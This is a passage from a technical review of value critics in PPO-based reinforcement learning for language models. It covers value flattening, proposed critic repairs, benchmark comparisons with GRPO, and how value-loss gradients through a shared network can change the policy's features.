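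Noise in the Monte Carlo values doesn't seem to explain the critic's errors. In a separate test with a fixed policy, a standard critic was right for 50.5% of all changes and 51.2% of those larger than one standard error.

These two studies share six authors, so they are closer to one line of evidence than two. *Bringing Value Models Back*, from a different team, gives a slightly more favorable picture of ordinary critics. The team sampled several possible next segments of a solution and checked how often the critic gave its highest value to the segment with the highest Monte Carlo value. The rate was 60% with two candidates, 39% with four and 20% with eight, compared with 50%, 25% and 12.5% for random guessing. An ordinary critic's values therefore contain a little information about individual steps.

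Flattening also occurs outside text. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* also trained critics on FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid of ice and tries to avoid the holes, and where predictions can be compared with the true values. Enlarging the grid without changing the training settings made the predictions smoother and less accurate.

### Does the loss favour flat predictions?

With a single reward at the end and $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, every position in a response has the same target, the outcome $R$. For predictions $v_1, \dots, v_T$ with mean $\bar v$, each error splits into two parts:

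$$v_t - R = (\bar v - R) + (v_t - \bar v).$$

Squaring this gives a cross term, $2(\bar v - R)(v_t - \bar v)$, which adds up to zero over the response because deviations from a mean always do. Averaged over the response, what remains is

$$\text{MSE} = (\bar v - R)^2 + \text{Var}(v) .$$

The mean squared error (MSE) equals the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance of the predictions. For example, if a critic predicts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in a response that succeeds, the squared errors are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.31. The mean prediction is 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25, and the variance is 0.06. A critic that predicted 0.5 throughout would have a loss of 0.25, even if 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 were the true values. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* calls the variance term an implicit variance penalty and treats it as one cause of flattening.

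The identity is correct, but it describes one response, and a critic learns from many. *TPPO* includes the standard derivation for the average case. For a given state $s$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V(s)-G)^2 \mid s\big] = \big(V(s)-V^\pi(s)\big)^2 + \text{Var}(G \mid s),$$

and the critic has no influence on the last term. The expected loss is therefore lowest when every prediction equals the true value, however much the true values vary within a response.

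A small example shows how the two results fit together. Suppose the policy starts with a 50% chance of success. By the middle of the response, it is equally likely to have found a good approach, which succeeds 80% of the time, or a bad one, which succeeds 20% of the time. The critic makes one prediction at the start and one in the middle.

| Average over many responses | Critic that always predicts 0.5 | Critic with the true values |
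|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the mean prediction | 0.25 | 0.1825 |
| Variance of the predictions | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Total loss | 0.25 | 0.205 |

The accurate critic has a variance penalty of 0.0225, but its first term is lower by three times that amount because its mean prediction is closer to the outcome. So the penalty cannot make flat predictions the best ones.

It can still hold back learning. A critic achieves that reduction in loss only once it can tell the good approach from the bad one. If it guessed between 0.8 and 0.2 at random in the middle, its loss would be 0.295, higher than the flat critic's. Until it has useful features, then, flat predictions give it the lowest loss. Finding those features also reduces the loss by only 0.045 in this case, leaving 0.205 that no critic can remove.

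The study's second explanation for the flattening is that neighbouring tokens produce similar updates. Successive states differ by one token, and the critic's hidden states for them are almost the same. For a linear value head, the gradient at position $t$ is $2(v_t - R)h_t$, so similar hidden states produce similar gradients. A response of several thousand tokens thus pushes the critic thousands of times in nearly the same direction, towards the outcome of that one response. The team found that gradients were similar at nearby positions and less so at distant ones. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that the similarity causes the flattening.

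The harm a flat critic does to the policy depends on $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, the main setting in both studies, the critic's errors mostly make the updates noisier, although over several passes they can also affect which tokens PPO clips. At a low $\lambda$, changes in predicted value that have the wrong sign assign credit to the wrong tokens.

### Training the critic at three positions

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* proposes a remedy called SP³O, which applies the value loss only at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the response, plus 95% if the response has at least 6,144 tokens. The critic still predicts a value at every token, and the rest of PPO stays the same.

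At 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the response, the squared error of SP³O's predictions was 36%, 11% and 21% lower than with ordinary PPO. SP³O trains its critic at these same points, so the improvement could be smaller between them. But on six prompts shown in the paper, the predictions follow the Monte Carlo values more closely over the whole response.

SP³O also improved the policy. Averaged over seven maths benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 45.6% with SP³O, 37.6% with PPO and 39.3% with GRPO. The 8B model scored 50.5%, 48.5% and 47.9%, respectively. The gain over PPO shrank from 8 points to 2 with the larger model, and on one benchmark, Minerva, that model did worse with SP³O than with either alternative.

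It is less clear why the remedy works. The variance identity holds regardless of the number of positions, so SP³O still penalises variation among those it trains. The remedy more likely works because it removes near-duplicate updates. The benefit persisted with up to eight positions and mostly disappeared at 16 and 64, which is consistent with this explanation.

Neither explanation fits well with the result of choosing the three positions at random, which gave the 4B model a score of 36.6%, slightly worse than with ordinary PPO. If the choice was uniform, the closest two positions would still be an eighth of the response apart on average, far enough to avoid most duplication. Coverage of the end of the response may partly explain the result. Without the extra position at 95%, the score was 44.1% and the repetition rate was 18.3%, compared with a repetition rate of 1.1% when that position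 was included.

### Critics and the group average

*Hista and Numca* makes a stronger claim, that PPO's critic collapses to GRPO's baseline, the average reward of all responses to the same prompt.

The team froze a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and collected about 5,000 partial responses to about 1,000 maths problems. They trained a critic on the frozen model's responses and compared its predictions with the average reward of 20 continuations. On unseen data, the critic's mean absolute error was 0.161 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.169 at $\lambda = 0.95$. Predicting the average reward of 40 responses to the problem for every state gave an error of 0.164. When the critic was trained on the test data, its errors were slightly lower, at 0.152 and 0.158. A plot of the differences showed that its individual predictions were also close to the 40-response average.

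The reference values in this test are noisy. For a state with a true value of 0.5, the average of 20 continuations has a mean absolute error of about 0.09, so even a perfect critic would appear to be off by that much there. The room for improvement is therefore smaller than an error of 0.16 suggests. Matching the average of 40 responses on unseen data is also notable, because the critic makes its prediction without sampling any of them. Together with value flattening, the result suggests that PPO critics learn how hard a problem is for the policy but much less about how a particular attempt is going.

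Numca, the simpler of the paper's two alternatives, uses the numbers in a solution as milestones. It groups responses that have produced the same numbers so far and averages their final rewards. If 6 of 40 responses have reached the same intermediate results and 5 of those 6 end correctly, the estimated value at that point is 0.83. Numca reduced the error to 0.136 on the maths problems. On science questions, where numbers are less informative, its error was 0.217, about the same as the 0.215 from using the group average.

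Adding Numca to GRPO raised a 1.5B maths model's scores by 1.2 to 3.1 points on five of six benchmark sets and lowered its score on the sixth by 0.9 points. Neither Numca nor the other alternative, Hista, trains a critic. Hista replaces the numbers with the language model's hidden states. It averages the rewards of sampled responses, giving more weight to those with similar hidden states. According to the paper, Hista beats the baselines in every domain of the benchmark.

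VinePPO had earlier taken the most direct approach. During training, it samples extra continuations from intermediate points and uses their average reward as the value, which avoids the critic's errors altogether. Sampling enough continuations for accurate estimates takes a lot of compute. *TPPO*'s evaluation used 128 continuations at each of nine points, or 1,152 per response. Nine at each point would total only 81, but the standard error at a true value of 0.5 would then be 0.17, larger than many of the changes the method is meant to detect.

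### Better starting values and targets

Most of the other repairs keep a learned critic, always with weights separate from the policy's, so the value loss doesn't update the policy. The same is true of SP³O, while Numca, Hista and VinePPO have no value loss. These methods' results therefore show how well a critic can predict, but not how training it would affect a trunk shared with the policy.

VC-PPO, from 2025, addresses two faults that appear in long responses. The first is initialisation bias, in which a critic copied from a reward model starts with badly wrong values. VC-PPO addresses this with critic warm-up. The second is reward decay. If the critic's targets use $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward hardly affects the targets of early tokens. Those targets come mostly from the critic's existing predictions, so early errors can last a long time. VC-PPO therefore sets $\lambda$ to 1 for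 the critic's targets.

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, a VC-PPO baseline using Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 50.4% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 50.2% for GRPO and 49.9% for RLOO. VC-PPO learned faster than both at first, but its lead faded. Value flattening also still occurred with these repairs in the PPO runs in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, which used $\lambda = 1$ and trained the critic alone for the first 20 batches.

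VAPO adds a $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages that depends on the length of the response, because $\lambda$ determines how much the final reward counts at distant tokens. At a distance of 1,000 tokens, the final reward has a weight of 0.61 with $\lambda = 0.9995$ and practically none with $\lambda = 0.95$. VAPO also loosens the upper clip on the policy's probability ratio and adds an extra loss on correct responses. Neither of these two changes concerns the critic, so it is hard to say how much of any gain comes from better values. *TPPO* reports that, in its own runs, VAPO scored 32.0% with Qwen3-4B-Base, below PPO's 34.6%, and 37.6% with the 8B model, where PPO scored 37.5%.

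DVPO pretrains the critic and then freezes it while the policy learns. The two networks therefore no longer have to adjust to each other's changes, but the true values still change as the policy improves, and a frozen critic's predictions don't update to match. A result from *Bringing Value Models Back* suggests that knowledge of the particular policy helps prediction a great deal. Given a partial solution and a short description of the policy, GPT-5 predicted the policy's chance of success with a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for an 8B critic trained on that policy's results.

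Pretraining can help a critic that continues to learn during the main run. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out long tasks in a Linux terminal, with a separate critic of the same size. They first trained the critic for one pass over a different set of tasks, and its explained variance then settled between 0.71 and 0.86. In an earlier run without this preparation, explained variance began at −33.6 and was negative at 30 of 58 recorded steps, so at those steps subtracting the critic's predictions made the advantages noisier.

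The two runs also used different tasks and rewards, so the warm-up may not explain the whole difference between them. A critic can also have high explained variance even if its predictions stay flat throughout each response. T1's reward is the number of automatic checks that the model's work passes, divided by 20. The maximum reward is therefore 0.2 on a task with four checks and 1 on a task with 20, and a critic could predict much of that difference from the task description alone.

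Yang and colleagues also found that a better critic doesn't always produce a better policy. In trial runs with a 27B model, raising the critic's learning rate made its explained variance first turn positive at step 30 instead of step 50, but the policy's reward stayed flat. They concluded that the reward was the bottleneck. When a model fails nearly every hard task and always gets zero, a critic can predict the zeros accurately, but the policy still has nothing to learn from.

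### Smaller critics, critics that reason and cumulative critics

AsyPPO is meant to reduce the compute critics need without making them less accurate. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that a critic with 0.6 billion parameters could guide a policy with 8 billion, though less well than a full-size critic could. Averaging the predictions of two small critics barely helped at first, because both started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, so their predictions were nearly identical. The team therefore split the responses to each prompt between the two critics, so that both learned from every prompt but from different responses.

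With this change and 5,000 training problems, AsyPPO reportedly outperformed ordinary PPO by more than 6% for a 4B policy and about 3% for 8B and 14B policies. Two 1.7B critics were enough for the 14B policy, and peak memory use fell by 20%. AsyPPO also uses disagreement between the critics to alter the policy's loss, for example by ignoring tokens on which they agree most. Altering the loss this way added about 6 points by itself when data was heavily reused, so the complete method's gains don't show how accurate its values are.

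*Bringing Value Models Back* instead argues that critics lack computation, and gives them more. An ordinary critic predicts in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Results from complexity theory suggest that some value functions need more sequential steps than any such network can perform. This argument concerns the worst case, and the values of partial maths solutions may not be among the hard cases. The paper also reports a more persuasive experiment, in which the team trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed 8B policy, ten times at each size. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the small ones, and the results varied widely between random seeds.

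An alternative critic, GenAC, is a language model that writes out its reasoning about a partial solution and then gives a score from 0 to 10. Dividing the score by 10 gives the value $\hat v$. The prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward. The critic first learns from some examples of GPT-5's reasoning, then by reinforcement learning with the reward $1 - (r - \hat v)^2$, where $r$ is the outcome of the response. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the expected reward is highest at $\hat v = p$, which is also the optimum of the ordinary value loss.

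Generative critics were more accurate at every size and improved as they grew. Their mean squared error was 0.053 instead of 0.067 on the training distribution. The advantage was larger on unfamiliar problems from AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, where the error was 0.025 instead of 0.052. The policy improved less. GenAC averaged 51.9% across six benchmarks, 1.5 points above VC-PPO, and most of the difference came from two of them. Each training iteration used about 2.1 times as many resources as with PPO.

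TPPO changes how the critic turns its outputs into values. For a reward of 0 or 1, Bayes' rule relates the true values before and after a token:

$$\text{logit}\,V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - \text{logit}\,V^\pi(s_t) = \log\frac{P(a_t \mid s_t,\ \text{success})}{P(a_t \mid s_t,\ \text{failure})},$$

where $\text{logit}\,V = \log\frac{V}{1-V}$. If a token raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, the odds go from 1 to 4, so the token must be four times as common in successful continuations as in failed ones. TPPO's critic outputs one number $f_\phi(s_i)$ at each position, adds up the numbers so far and converts the sum into a probability:

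$$\hat V_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f_\phi(s_i)\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

The only training target is still the outcome of the response, but the loss is cross-entropy instead of squared error. The individual numbers are not guaranteed to match the true likelihood ratios.

TPPO raised the average over seven maths benchmarks from 34.6% to 41.6% with Qwen3-4B-Base and from 37.5% to 45.9% with the 8B model. Tracking improved much less. With a fixed policy and the same loss, the new critic predicted the direction of changes correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic. During full training, the lead over PPO was 4 to 7 points at the later checkpoints.

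The team also reports that the signs of the advantages agreed with those from Monte Carlo values 15 to 20 points more often. This increase may have little to do with tracking. At $\lambda = 1$, an advantage is the outcome minus the prediction. When outcomes are 0 or 1, any prediction strictly between them therefore makes the advantage positive for a success and negative for a failure. TPPO's formula keeps every prediction in that range, but an ordinary linear head can predict 1.1 for a response that succeeds, which makes its advantage negative. Limiting a standard critic's output to the same range, with the same loss, improved the policy, although TPPO still did better.

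### Critics against critic-free methods

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a June 2026 survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues, reports that critic-free methods still dominate practice, though some researchers see advantages in critics for long tasks. The critic papers published since then suggest renewed interest, and three of the methods have been compared directly with both PPO and GRPO.

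| Method | Policy before training | Repaired critic | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP³O | Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.6% | 37.6% | 39.3% |
| SP³O | Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.5% | 48.5% | 47.9% |
| TPPO | Qwen3-4B-Base | 41.6% | 34.6% | 35.4% |
| TPPO | Qwen3-8B-Base | 45.9% | 37.5% | 38.5% |
| GenAC | Qwen3-8B-Base | 51.9% | 50.4% (VC-PPO) | 50.2% |

Critic-based PPO scores between 1.7 points below and 0.6 points above GRPO without the new repairs, and between 1.7 and 7.4 points above it with them. The results without the repairs are what one would expect if an ordinary critic provides little more than the group average does.

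However, the developers of each method ran these comparisons themselves and had more reason to tune their own method than the baselines. Other differences between the papers in the table also changed the scores more than any repair to the critic did. The SP³O and TPPO papers test Qwen3-8B-Base on nearly the same seven benchmarks and give it almost the same score before training, 23.6% and 23.1%. Yet GRPO reaches 47.9% in one paper and 38.5% in the other, and plain PPO in the first beats the improved critic in the second. The two teams used different training problems, among other things. Results also vary by model. With Llama 3.2 3B, TPPO scored 19.9% and GRPO 19.0%.

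The case for critics is stronger when the trainer can sample only one response per prompt, since GRPO then has no other responses to compare it with. In that setting, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 44.9% with TPPO, close to TPPO's result with eight responses, and 37.4% with ordinary PPO.

T1 also used one attempt per task, because each attempt can involve hundreds of commands. PPO raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks, from 49.4% to 64.0% over three passes through the training tasks. Yang and colleagues also tried GRPO with the same reward and hardware, and it solved 51.7% of the tasks at both step 10 and step 20. They did not score later GRPO checkpoints, so the comparison shows that GRPO started slowly but not what score it would have reached.

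## By what route can training the critic change the policy's features?

When the policy and critic share a trunk, backpropagation carries the gradient of the value loss through the value head into the hidden state that the token head also reads, and then into the layers below. Training the critic therefore updates layers that the policy uses, which can change what the model writes.

### Two gradients on one hidden state

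For a single position in a response, let $h$ be the hidden state, $w$ the value head's weights and $G$ the return. Leaving out the head's constant, the prediction is $V = w \cdot h$. With half the squared error as the loss, so that no factor of 2 appears,

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(V-G)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = (V-G)\,w .$$

Gradient descent moves $h$ along $w$ when the prediction is too low and in the opposite direction when it is too high.

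The trainer can't change $h$ itself, only the weights that produce it. If the last layer computes $h = Wz$ from an input $z$, the gradient on its weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = (V-G)\,w z^\top ,$$

and the gradient on $z$ is $(V-G)\,W^\top w$. The same calculation then applies to the layer that produced $z$, and so on down to the bottom of the network. A transformer's hidden state also draws on earlier tokens through attention, so the gradient reaches the computations at those positions too.

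Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, study this gradient in a two-layer linear network. They point out that it changes the features only in directions that the training data covers. After one step of size $\eta$ on the input $z$, the hidden state for a different input $z'$ changes by

$$-\eta\,(V-G)\,(z \cdot z')\,w .$$

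Inputs similar to $z$ therefore move almost as much as $z$ does, and inputs orthogonal to $z$ do not move. In a language model, training the critic on maths solutions would probably most affect text that the model represents in a similar way.

The policy's gradient acts on the same hidden state. The token head has a vector $u_j$ for each token $j$, and the token's logit is $u_j \cdot h$. If the policy sampled token $a$ and its advantage is $\hat A$, the policy-gradient step moves $h$ along

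$$\hat A\,\nabla_h \log \pi(a \mid s) = \hat A\,\Big(u_a - \sum_j \pi(j \mid s)\,u_j\Big).$$

This is also PPO's gradient at the start of the updates on each batch, because clipping has no first-order effect there (Schulman et al.).

At $\lambda = 1$ the advantage is $G - V$, so the value loss moves $h$ along $\hat A\,w$. The policy and value gradients then share the factor $\hat A$ and differ only in direction and in the coefficient on the value loss. The policy gradient's direction depends on which token was sampled, while the value gradient's direction is always $w$.

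### A worked example

Suppose there are only two tokens, whose logits are the two entries of $h$. Let $h = (1, 0)$ and $w = (0.5, -0.5)$. The first token then has a probability of about 0.731, and the critic predicts 0.5. The response succeeds, so $G = 1$.

The gradient of the value loss on $h$ is $(0.5 - 1)\,w = (-0.25, 0.25)$. If $h$ could move freely and the value-loss coefficient times the step size were 0.1, one step would move $h$ to $(1.025, -0.025)$. The critic's prediction would rise from 0.5 to 0.525. The probability of the first token would also rise, to about 0.741, even without a policy loss.

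The next table compares this step with a policy-gradient step that also has size 0.1 and uses the advantage of 0.5.

| Source of the update | Token sampled | Change in $h$ | New probability of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value loss | Either | (0.025, −0.025) | 0.741 |
| Policy gradient | First | (0.013, −0.013) | 0.736 |
| Policy gradient | Second | (−0.037, 0.037) | 0.716 |

If the successful response began with the second token, the policy gradient makes that token more likely, but the value loss makes the first token more likely. If we applied both losses, the value loss would undo about two thirds of the policy gradient's update.

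If $w$ were $(0.5, 0.5)$, the critic's prediction would again rise from 0.5 to 0.525, but both logits would increase by 0.025, so the probabilities would not change. The value loss can therefore change the policy's features without changing its behavior. In a real model, with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, few changes to the hidden state would leave every probability the same, though many might have only a small effect.

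*Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020), a variant of PPO developed for video games, encourages changes of this harmless kind. It gives the policy network an extra value head and trains it in occasional separate phases, with a KL penalty for changing the policy's action probabilities. In the two-token example, such a penalty would resist a move along $(1, -1)$ but not one along $(1, 1)$.

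### When the value loss changes the trunk most

Starting the value head at zero, as OpenAI did in 2019, protects the trunk only on the first step. In the example, a head starting at $(0, 0)$ would move to $(0.1, 0)$ after one step of size 0.1. The next step would raise the first logit by 0.009 and the first token's probability from 0.731 to 0.733.

Kumar and colleagues' theory predicts that features will be distorted whether the head starts at zero or at random values. To reduce the distortion, they train the head first with the features frozen, then train the whole network. On image-classification tasks, this changed the features 10 to 100 times less than training everything from the start, and accuracy on images unlike the training data was 10% higher on average. Critic warm-up behind a stop-gradient would do the same for a shared trunk, but the benefit might not last as long because the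 values the critic learns to predict change during training, unlike a classifier's labels.

Changing the features less isn't always better. *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023) gives an image-recognition example in which finetuning worked better from a partly trained head than from an untrained or fully trained one.

The size of the gradient on $h$ also depends on how wrong the critic is. Averaged over many continuations from the same state $s$, this gradient is $(V - V^\pi(s))\,w$, which is zero if the critic predicts the true value, although single outcomes still move $h$ back and forth. The policy gradient does not average to zero while some tokens are better than others. The value loss should therefore have its largest effect on the trunk early in training, when the critic is least accurate, which is also when Stiennon and colleagues feared that it would damage the pretrained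 policy.

These errors can also build value features. Suppose two partial solutions have true values of 0.8 and 0.2, and the critic predicts 0.5 for both. On average, the value loss moves one hidden state along $w$ and the other the opposite way, so the two become easier to tell apart. But the same weights produce both hidden states, so the two updates nearly cancel if the layers below represent the solutions almost identically. The value loss can probably strengthen a distinction that the trunk already makes more easily than it can create a new one, which may help explain why critics often learn little about individual steps.

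The value loss can change the trunk even when every normalised advantage is zero. At $\lambda = 1$, if every response in a batch succeeds with a return of 1 and the critic predicts 0.5 throughout, every advantage is 0.5. Subtracting the batch mean makes them all zero, so the policy loss has no gradient, but the value loss still moves the trunk towards higher predictions. Without normalisation, a zero advantage at $\lambda = 1$ means that the prediction equals the return, so the value loss has no gradient either.

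Something similar happens when the policy is nearly certain of a token. At a probability of 0.99 and an advantage of 0.5, the policy gradient in the two-token example would have entries of only 0.005, compared with 0.25 for the value loss. The probabilities would hardly change in either case, but the value loss would change the features far more.

*Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identifies these differences in scale and direction as a problem for shared networks. *DNA* (2022) measures the noise in both tasks and finds the policy gradient much noisier than value learning, so it recommends larger minibatches for the policy. In a shared trunk, a modest but consistent gradient from the value loss may therefore add up over many steps, while much of the policy's larger gradient cancels out.

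### Closing the direct route

With a stop-gradient or a separate critic, the value loss contributes no gradient to the policy's trunk, however large the loss becomes, so it cannot directly change the policy's features.

Even when the policy and critic are separate networks, clipping their gradients together lets the critic affect the policy's updates. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) describes a PPO library that did this, using one optimiser for both networks. Suppose the policy's gradient has length 0.5, the critic's has length 10, and the limit is 1. The combined length is about 10, so the trainer shrinks both gradients tenfold, although the policy's gradient was already within the limit. The paper's fix was to give each network its own optimiser. Joint clipping changes the size of the policy's gradient but not its direction, so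 it can't train the policy's features to predict reward.

### The indirect route through the advantages

A separate critic still influences the policy through the advantages, which determine which tokens PPO reinforces. Suppose the policy in the example samples the first token and the response succeeds. If the critic predicts 0.5, the advantage is 0.5 and the policy step raises the token's probability to 0.736. If it predicts 0.9, the advantage is 0.1 and the probability rises only to 0.732.

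In both cases $h$ moves along the policy's own direction, and $w$ doesn't appear in the update. The critic determines the update's size and sign, but the update doesn't train $h$ to predict the return.

The critic's influence also depends on $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, apart from clipping and normalisation, the critic affects only the noise in the update. At $\lambda = 0$, if the reward comes only at the end, the policy learns to choose tokens that raise the critic's prediction, whether or not the critic is right. This may require features that distinguish promising continuations from others, and some of these features could also predict reward.

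Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) looked for this indirect influence in agents that play video games, in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They gave the policy and critic separate networks and optimisers, so the critic could affect the policy only through the advantages. When they gave the critic an extra training objective, the information in the policy's features often changed in the same way as in the critic's, though less strongly.

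They considered two explanations. The critic's advantages might train the policy to extract more value information from the screen, or they might lead it into parts of the game where the screen contains more of that information. To decide between them, the team estimated how much information about future reward the screen contained and what fraction of it was present in the policy's features. In PPO, the fraction didn't change significantly but the amount on the screen usually did, which favors the second explanation.

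A language model writes most of its own input, so something similar could happen in text. A policy might learn to write solutions that show more clearly whether they are going well, for example by checking intermediate results. Reward would then be easier to predict from the policy's activations, even if the network were no better at judging solutions. The effect may be weaker when $\lambda = 1$, since the critic then has little influence on the average update.

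### Three claims and how to test them

Three claims each need a different experiment: that expected reward can be read from the policy's activations, that training the critic put that information there, and that the policy uses it to choose tokens.

A probe can test whether expected reward is readable from the policy's hidden states. The researcher records hidden states at many points in the policy's responses, makes a Monte Carlo estimate of the value at each point, and trains a small predictor on some prompts and tests it on others. The probe has to do better than a guess based on the prompt alone, because a feature for problem difficulty would already predict much of the reward. When the policy and critic share a trunk, an accurate linear value head is itself a successful probe.

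To show that critic training put information into the policy's features, researchers need matched runs that differ only in whether the value loss reaches the shared trunk. A stop-gradient between the trunk and the value head blocks the value loss, but it may also make the head's predictions less accurate. The advantages would then differ between runs too, and the comparison would mix the value loss's direct effect on the trunk with the critic's indirect effect through the advantages.

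A cleaner comparison could use the design from Cobbe and colleagues, in which an extra value head serves only to train the policy's features and a separate critic supplies the advantages. A researcher could keep the separate critic in both runs and let the extra head's gradient into the trunk in only one, using a stop-gradient to block it in the other. A researcher could also add the same extra head to GRPO.

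The two policies will still drift apart during training and write different responses. Probing both on the same texts prevents a difference in writing from looking like a difference in features. Each policy also needs its own Monte Carlo values. Probing the starting model would show how much of the information was new, and running several random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

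A successful probe on a single trained policy can't replace this comparison, because the information may have come from pretraining or from policy updates. Garcin and colleagues found 37% more value information in the features of a policy with a separate critic than in those of a shared network, although no value loss had trained the separate policy. Someone who probed only the shared network could easily have attributed its value information to the value head.

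Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that policy updates alone can carry a signal about value. In their account, the gradients passed back through a transformer's attention layers approximate the value gradient, which is the rate at which expected reward changes as the model's internal state changes. This differs from the gradient of a value loss and needs no critic. Their result concerns the training signal, so it doesn't show that a trained policy stores a readable prediction of reward. It does give one more reason not to assume that such a prediction, if found, must come from a critic.

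Similar features in the policy and a separate critic aren't good evidence either, because the two often start from the same supervised model, as *VinePPO* (2024) notes.

Whether the policy uses the information is a causal question, so answering it requires changing the value feature while the model is running and observing the effect on its output. One way is to remove the component of $h$ along $w$. In the two-token example with $w = (0.5, -0.5)$, this turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the first token's probability falls from 0.731 to 0.5. With $w = (0.5, 0.5)$, it turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0.5, -0.5)$, and the probability stays at 0.731. A probe would read 0.5 from the original hidden state in both cases, so its accuracy can't show whether the policy uses the value feature.

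A policy may have little use for expected reward, even when it is easy to read from the policy's features. Garcin and colleagues describe an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The right choice depends only on whether the current part is defective, while the expected reward also depends on how many parts are left.

Any large enough change to the hidden state will disturb the output, so researchers who intervene on the value direction also need to test random directions with changes of the same size. A direction that predicts reward may also encode something else, such as a preference for a particular word. In the case where the probability fell to 0.5, the value direction was the same as the direction that separates the two tokens, so the result would not show that the policy was using a prediction of reward. Better evidence would be a specific change in behavior that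 such a prediction should cause. For example, lowering the value feature halfway through a correct solution might make the model recheck its work more often than an equally large change in a random direction does.

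## What happened when policy and value were trained in one network?

The most careful comparisons of shared and separate networks used agents that play video games or control simulated robots. Those networks are small, so researchers can train each design many times. Language models cost far more to train, and most results for them come from systems built for other purposes.

### What separate networks learned in video games

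Garcin and colleagues trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games in which a program generates each level from a random seed. The agent sees an image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses among 15 actions. For each game, they trained the agent on 200 levels for 25 million steps, then tested it on levels it had never seen. They used PPO, Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) and DCPG, a close variant of PPG, and trained each with a shared network and with separate policy and value networks.

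To find out what the networks had learned, they estimated mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a network's features $Z$ and the return $V$, it is

$$I(Z;V) = \sum_{z,v} p(z,v)\,\log\frac{p(z,v)}{p(z)\,p(v)} .$$

A percentage change in mutual information isn't the same as a percentage change in accuracy. Suppose half of an agent's states lead to a win and half to a loss. A feature that always tells the two apart carries 1 bit of information about the outcome, while one that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits. Raising 0.53 bits by 37% gives 0.73 bits, which corresponds to about 95% accuracy.

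Real features take continuous values, so the team estimated the information from the distances between neighbouring data points, using 4,096 time steps from each trained agent. They defined the return as the discounted reward the agent went on to collect. The estimate covers information in any form, including forms a linear value head could not decode.

The table gives the results for PPO, as changes from the shared network.

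| What the features reveal | Separate policy | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| The return | +37% | +41% |
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states follow one another | −96% | +324% |

The separate policy's features gained 37% even though it was trained without a value loss. The separate critic was trained solely to predict the return, and its features gained only slightly more.

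The separate policy network was not noticeably better at extracting information about the return. Its features held 90.1% of what the game's images contained about it, compared with 89.3% for the shared network's features, with standard errors of 4 and 2 points respectively. Instead, the images the separate agents saw contained more of this information. Better play may explain part of the increase, in addition to the critic's influence on data collection, because the separate agents also scored higher and stronger players see different screens.

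Both shares are probably somewhat too high. The estimated information is sometimes lower for the images than for the features computed from them, which is impossible, and the team counts those cases as 100%.

By contrast, the policy's share of the information about the training level fell from 65.2% to 52.3%, a statistically significant drop. So in this respect the network itself had changed, learning to discard some of the details that distinguish one level from another.

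Some of that 20% drop in PPO could come from training the policy's features for fewer passes, rather than from the missing value loss. The shared network made three passes over each batch of data, while in the separate design the policy made one pass and the critic nine. In their PPG experiments, Garcin and colleagues found that extra gradient updates were the main cause of increased level information.

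Network size is a less likely explanation. Two networks have twice as many parameters as one, but the separate design still scored higher than a shared network with four times its parameters.

### Why a policy might be better off without value features

Level information matters because an agent that recognises individual levels can memorise what to do in each one. Garcin and colleagues use an earlier result to bound the difference between an agent's average return on its training levels and on all levels:

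$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z;L)} .$$

Here $|L|$ is the number of training levels, $D$ is the width of the range of possible values, and $Z$ is the policy's features. With 200 levels, the upper bound is $0.1\,D\sqrt{I(Z;L)}$. If the features identified every level perfectly, they would hold $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$ nats of information, and the bound would be $0.23D$. Reducing the information by 20% lowers the bound by about 11%. The actual gap may be much smaller than the bound.

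Value prediction can add to this kind of memorisation. Suppose an agent reaches the same gap in the floor in two levels of a game. It should jump in both, but one level has nine coins left beyond the gap and the other has one. The policy only needs to recognise the gap, but the critic also has to recognise the level, because the expected reward depends on how many coins are left. In a shared network, the value loss would train the trunk to tell the two levels apart, and the policy could then learn a separate rule for each level instead of one rule for gaps.

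Mutual information separates the two kinds of value knowledge:

$$I(Z;V) = I(Z;V \mid L) + \big[I(Z;L) - I(Z;L \mid V)\big] .$$

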